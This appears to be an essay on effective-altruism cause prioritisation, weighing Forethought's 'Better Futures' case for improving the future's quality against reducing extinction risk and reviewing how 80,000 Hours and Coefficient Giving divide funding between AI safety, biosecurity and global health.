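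A future with a quality of 10% could still be wonderful. MacAskill notes that people in rich countries today live much as medieval peasants imagined paradise, yet their societies are far from perfect. A future society could likewise seem like a utopia to us and still miss out on most of the value it could have had, for example because of a subtle moral mistake that nobody cares to correct.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Trammell, uses "survival" in a special sense: humanity survives unless something locks in a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. An AI takeover that left people alive but made the future worthless would count as a failure to survive. But a future stuck forever at 5% of its potential would count as survival, even though many longtermists would call it an existential catastrophe.

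The supplement's preferred measure of scale is how far each factor is from its maximum. With P at 0.9 and Q at 0.2, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.8. Closing 1% of the gap in Q adds 0.0072 to the value of the future, compared with 0.0002 for P, so work on quality has 36 times the scale. The next table compares the two measures, using the supplement's figures and the example above.

| P | Q | Value of one point of Q, in points of P | Value of closing 1% of the gap in Q, relative to P |
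|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

Where a dollar does the most good depends on neglectedness and tractability as well as scale, so the supplement gives guesses for those too. Most people badly want to stay alive, and by the supplement's estimate, avoiding a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans is worth over $1 trillion to them. Hardly anyone would pay to stop their distant descendants from making a moral mistake. The supplement's guess is that quality is therefore 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable.

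If those two factors cancel, the difference in scale remains, which the supplement estimates at around 100 times. Taken literally, this means that work on quality does about 100 times as much good per dollar. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least roughly comparable. That caution is wise because nobody has good evidence for the tractability figure, and the advantage would disappear if quality were 10,000 times less tractable.

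An earlier forum post, *Urgency vs. Patience*, used the same model and leaned the other way. It borrows Ord's idea that a big effort could cut existential risk this century from a third to a sixth, which would raise the chance of survival from two thirds to five sixths, an increase of a quarter. To do as much good, research on priorities would have to make the future a quarter better. The post suggests that this is much harder, partly because later minds could do that research far better than people today. But if Q is only 0.2, making the future a quarter better means raising Q by five percentage points, while Ord's big effort has to raise P by almost 17. The two sides use the same arithmetic, so they disagree mainly about how hard it is to raise P or Q by a point.

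### Replies to *Better Futures*

The series persuaded some readers, and *The case for trying to make good futures better* reports that it "pretty dramatically changed my mind". Critics mostly doubt that anyone can improve Q on purpose. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, had already argued that long-run trajectories are too complex, and the evidence too thin, to identify projects that reliably improve the future.

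Forethought agrees that if its case fails, it probably fails here. Its best answer is that AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago, and became tractable because people did basic research and founded organisations. It also suggests starting with small versions of the big problems. For instance, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for sharing resources outside the solar system. This is a reasonable argument for exploring the area, but one field's success is weak evidence that another will succeed.

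A second objection is that the donor rarely has to choose between survival and quality. The forum user jackva argued, before the series came out, that few projects predictably affect only one of them. This is true of much AI work, since preventing a takeover and preventing a coup may need the same security measures. But some projects do mainly help one, such as a stockpile of respirators for survival or a plan for the legal rights of digital minds for quality.

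MacAskill's conclusion doesn't depend on a high chance of survival (P), although several people who commented on his announcement thought his estimate of P was far too high, given how hard alignment might be. A point of Q is worth more than a point of P whenever P is larger than Q, so if Q is 0.1, this holds even with an 89% chance of catastrophe. At that level, a point of Q is worth only slightly more than a point of P, and anyone who thinks survival is easier to improve should work on survival.

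The model also assumes that a future saved from catastrophe is expected to be as good as the average future. Forethought questions this with an example. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 0.01 and a 38% risk. The average quality is 0.1. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the future saved has an expected quality of only 0.019. In this example, preventing a catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the model implies.

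The futures most at risk from AI could be among the best ones. One commenter points out that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has driven much of human progress. A world under a single power might therefore be safer but have a worse future.

Quality could even be negative. Another commenter fears that people will create vast numbers of digital minds for their own use, and that those minds will suffer. If the expected value of Q were below zero, raising P would do harm. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in 2026, Moorhouse said the series left such futures out to keep its argument focused, not because they are very unlikely.

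Humanity could survive into a bad future, which is a reason to work on improving the future's quality rather than on preventing extinction. But particular projects to improve it may be risky. If governments gave digital minds full political rights, for example, those minds could quickly outnumber human voters. Preventing extinction has more predictable results than such projects.

A philosopher in the same thread asked why anyone should aim for a near-perfect future when, according to the series, people are likely to miss it, and suggested that steady improvements to society might achieve more. MacAskill had already partly answered this in his announcement. He aims for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a very good future, rather than a particular utopia. He thinks viatopia would probably include very low existential risk, so even this approach to improving the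 quality of the future involves work on survival.

### How near AGI changes the other causes

Some causes lose most of their value if AGI is close. A child who starts school at five in 2027 won't vote until about 2040, two years after Ord's median date for transformative AI, so better schools would probably come too late to affect how governments handle it. Forethought accepts that work on neglected questions about quality has the same problem. AI safety took many years to become a useful field, and a new field might not be ready before superintelligence arrives. Forethought says this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away, and Taylor and MacAskill found that the case for it is strongest if AI arrives much later than that.

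AI makes other causes more urgent. Coefficient Giving warns that AI could make it easier for people to develop new biological weapons. Suppose AI raises the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic from 0.03% to 0.15% for ten years, after which better defences end the danger. Respirators that last those ten years would guard against a total risk of about 1.5% instead of 0.3%, which makes them five times as valuable. War between great powers may also be especially likely just before superintelligence, when each country fears the other will gain a decisive lead. A project that lowers this danger for ten years could be worth more than a better one that takes thirty years to work.

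Preventing an AI takeover may matter more than preventing a pandemic, though the reason is speculative. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. An AI that took over and spread through space could stop such a successor from emerging. If a successor had a 50% chance of appearing, and its future would be as good as ours, preventing extinction by pandemic would protect half as much long-run value as it would if no successor could appear, though the people killed would lose just as much in either case.

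Work on other causes becomes part of preparing for AI. Someone who wants to improve humanity's values might once have worked on school reform, but could now study what kind of character companies should give their AI systems. Someone who wants to protect democracy could work on preventing AI-enabled coups. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes work on AI rights, space governance and better collective decision-making.

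MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for starting early, in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, has limits. According to the supplement, later AI systems will do much of the work on problems that arise late, so work done now may turn out to be irrelevant, but some of it could still be very valuable even after a 90% discount for this. The discount should be smaller where an opportunity will close early, or where work done now affects how people use AI advice later.

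### Dividing the effort

A community that wants to do as much good as possible should move effort between causes until the last dollar spent on each does equal good. If the last dollar spent on pandemics does twice as much good as the last dollar spent on AI, moving a dollar from AI to pandemics does more good overall. Each move narrows the difference, because returns diminish as spending on a cause grows.

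Suppose again that each doubling of the money spent on a cause adds a fixed amount of good: 6 units for AI, 3 for pandemics and 1 for everything else. The good done by an extra dollar is then proportional to the cause's units divided by the money it already has. The community therefore does the most good by dividing its money in the same proportions as the units, with 60% for AI, 30% for pandemics and 10% for everything else. This split is best even if everyone is certain which cause is most important.

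The donor's gift is too small to affect these proportions, so she should give all of it to whichever cause is furthest below its share. Suppose other people have put 75% of the money into AI, 15% into pandemics and 10% into the rest. Her next dollar then does 6 ÷ 75 = 0.08 units of good in AI, 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 in pandemics and 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 in the rest. She should therefore give everything to pandemic prevention, even though AI is the most important cause and should get most of the money overall.

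Expertise takes years to build, which gives the student a further reason to choose one cause. If he spends half his career on machine learning and half on virology, he may never become good at either. Fit also matters more for him than for the donor, whose dollars are worth the same in any field. Suppose an average person does 3 units of good in AI safety and 2 in biosecurity. If the student would be average at AI safety but twice as good as average at biosecurity, he should choose biosecurity, where he would do 4 units of good. Forethought expects fit to decide many career choices, since a good mixture includes plenty of work on both survival and quality.

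Moral uncertainty can greatly change the proportions. The *Better Futures* essays distinguish an easygoing view, on which many possible futures are nearly as good as the best one, from a fussy view, on which only a very narrow range is. Suppose the donor thinks the two views are equally likely, and that Q is 0.9 on the easygoing view and 0.05 on the fussy one. If P is 0.9, a point of Q is worth one point of P on the easygoing view and 18 on the fussy one. But the average Q is 0.475, so overall a point of Q is worth only about 1.9 points of P. This assumes that both views value the best possible future equally, and there is no agreed way to compare moral views on one scale.

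Funders may also be uncertain about longtermism itself, because some of their staff and donors don't accept it. Coefficient Giving says it has tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar spent within causes, but only sometimes across them. Comparing malaria nets with AI safety requires deciding how much future people count, so a funder that is unsure may prefer to give each view its own budget.

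Another practical limit of the rule is that it compares only opportunities that already exist. According to the letter, many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation. A cause that looks unpromising at the margin may therefore contain excellent projects that nobody has started, which is a good reason to spend a little on exploring neglected causes before dismissing them.

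### What organisations have done

80,000 Hours, the career advice group that interviewed MacAskill, made the clearest move towards AI. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (March 2025) announced that the group would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. The group had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. It now thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that people had limited time to influence AI before laws and norms settled. It kept its older material online but planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

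80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet" and that other causes would become more neglected as a result. It invited others to found replacements, such as a career service for the parts of biosecurity and nuclear security that don't overlap with AI. Inviting replacements follows the rule of equal returns. One group can reasonably specialise, but the next person's work on the causes it leaves then becomes more valuable.

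Critics objected more to how the group made the change than to its reasons. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* accepts that the move may be justified but complains of too little transparency and consultation. The forum user untanglerfish asked the group to commit publicly to returning to a broad focus if, for example, AI failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The group had said it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong but had not named any. Arden Koehler, replying to another critic, wanted more research comparing causes and said it was hard to stay open to changing course while pursuing one aim with enough focus. The faster AI progress of 2026 makes the change look better, but a public test would still have been useful.

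Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has continued to fund other work alongside AI safety. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety and 6% to biosecurity. AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025, so the early part of the AI boom didn't displace biosecurity funding. Both budgets have grown steeply in 2026.

Ord's estimates suggest a lower ratio. If each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of either risk, AI should get about three times as much as engineered pandemics, because Ord thinks it is three times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Two good reasons for a higher ratio are that governments already spend heavily on public health and that people now expect powerful AI sooner than they did when Ord made his estimates. The calculation is too rough to show that the funder is wrong, but it doesn't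 support moving biosecurity money into AI.

Global health still gets a very large share of Coefficient Giving's funding. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) puts the funder's commitments to the charity evaluator GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028. The $1 billion committed for 2026 is about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety this year. Some of the reasons for giving soon apply to both causes: the funder expects much more money to arrive later, and charities need time to grow before they can use it.

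Other longtermist funders lean further towards AI. Manifund estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will increase its AI safety giving from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and that the Swiss foundation Macroscopic Ventures will increase its giving from $30 million to $100 million. Some of the donors behind AI safety funding have invested in AI companies. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donors, moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a non-profit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

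In October 2025, MacAskill argued that the effective altruism movement should treat a good transition to a society with AGI as a major focus, "but far from the only focus", and should define that transition far more broadly than people in AI safety usually do. He rejected two attitudes he described as common: that AI safety has left the movement behind, and that the movement should return to its classic causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

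This proposal has the same weakness as *Better Futures*, which is that new fields may not be ready in time. It is most convincing for people who can contribute almost immediately, such as a lawyer who could draft rules against AI-enabled coups in 2027, and less convincing for a student who would first need five years of training.
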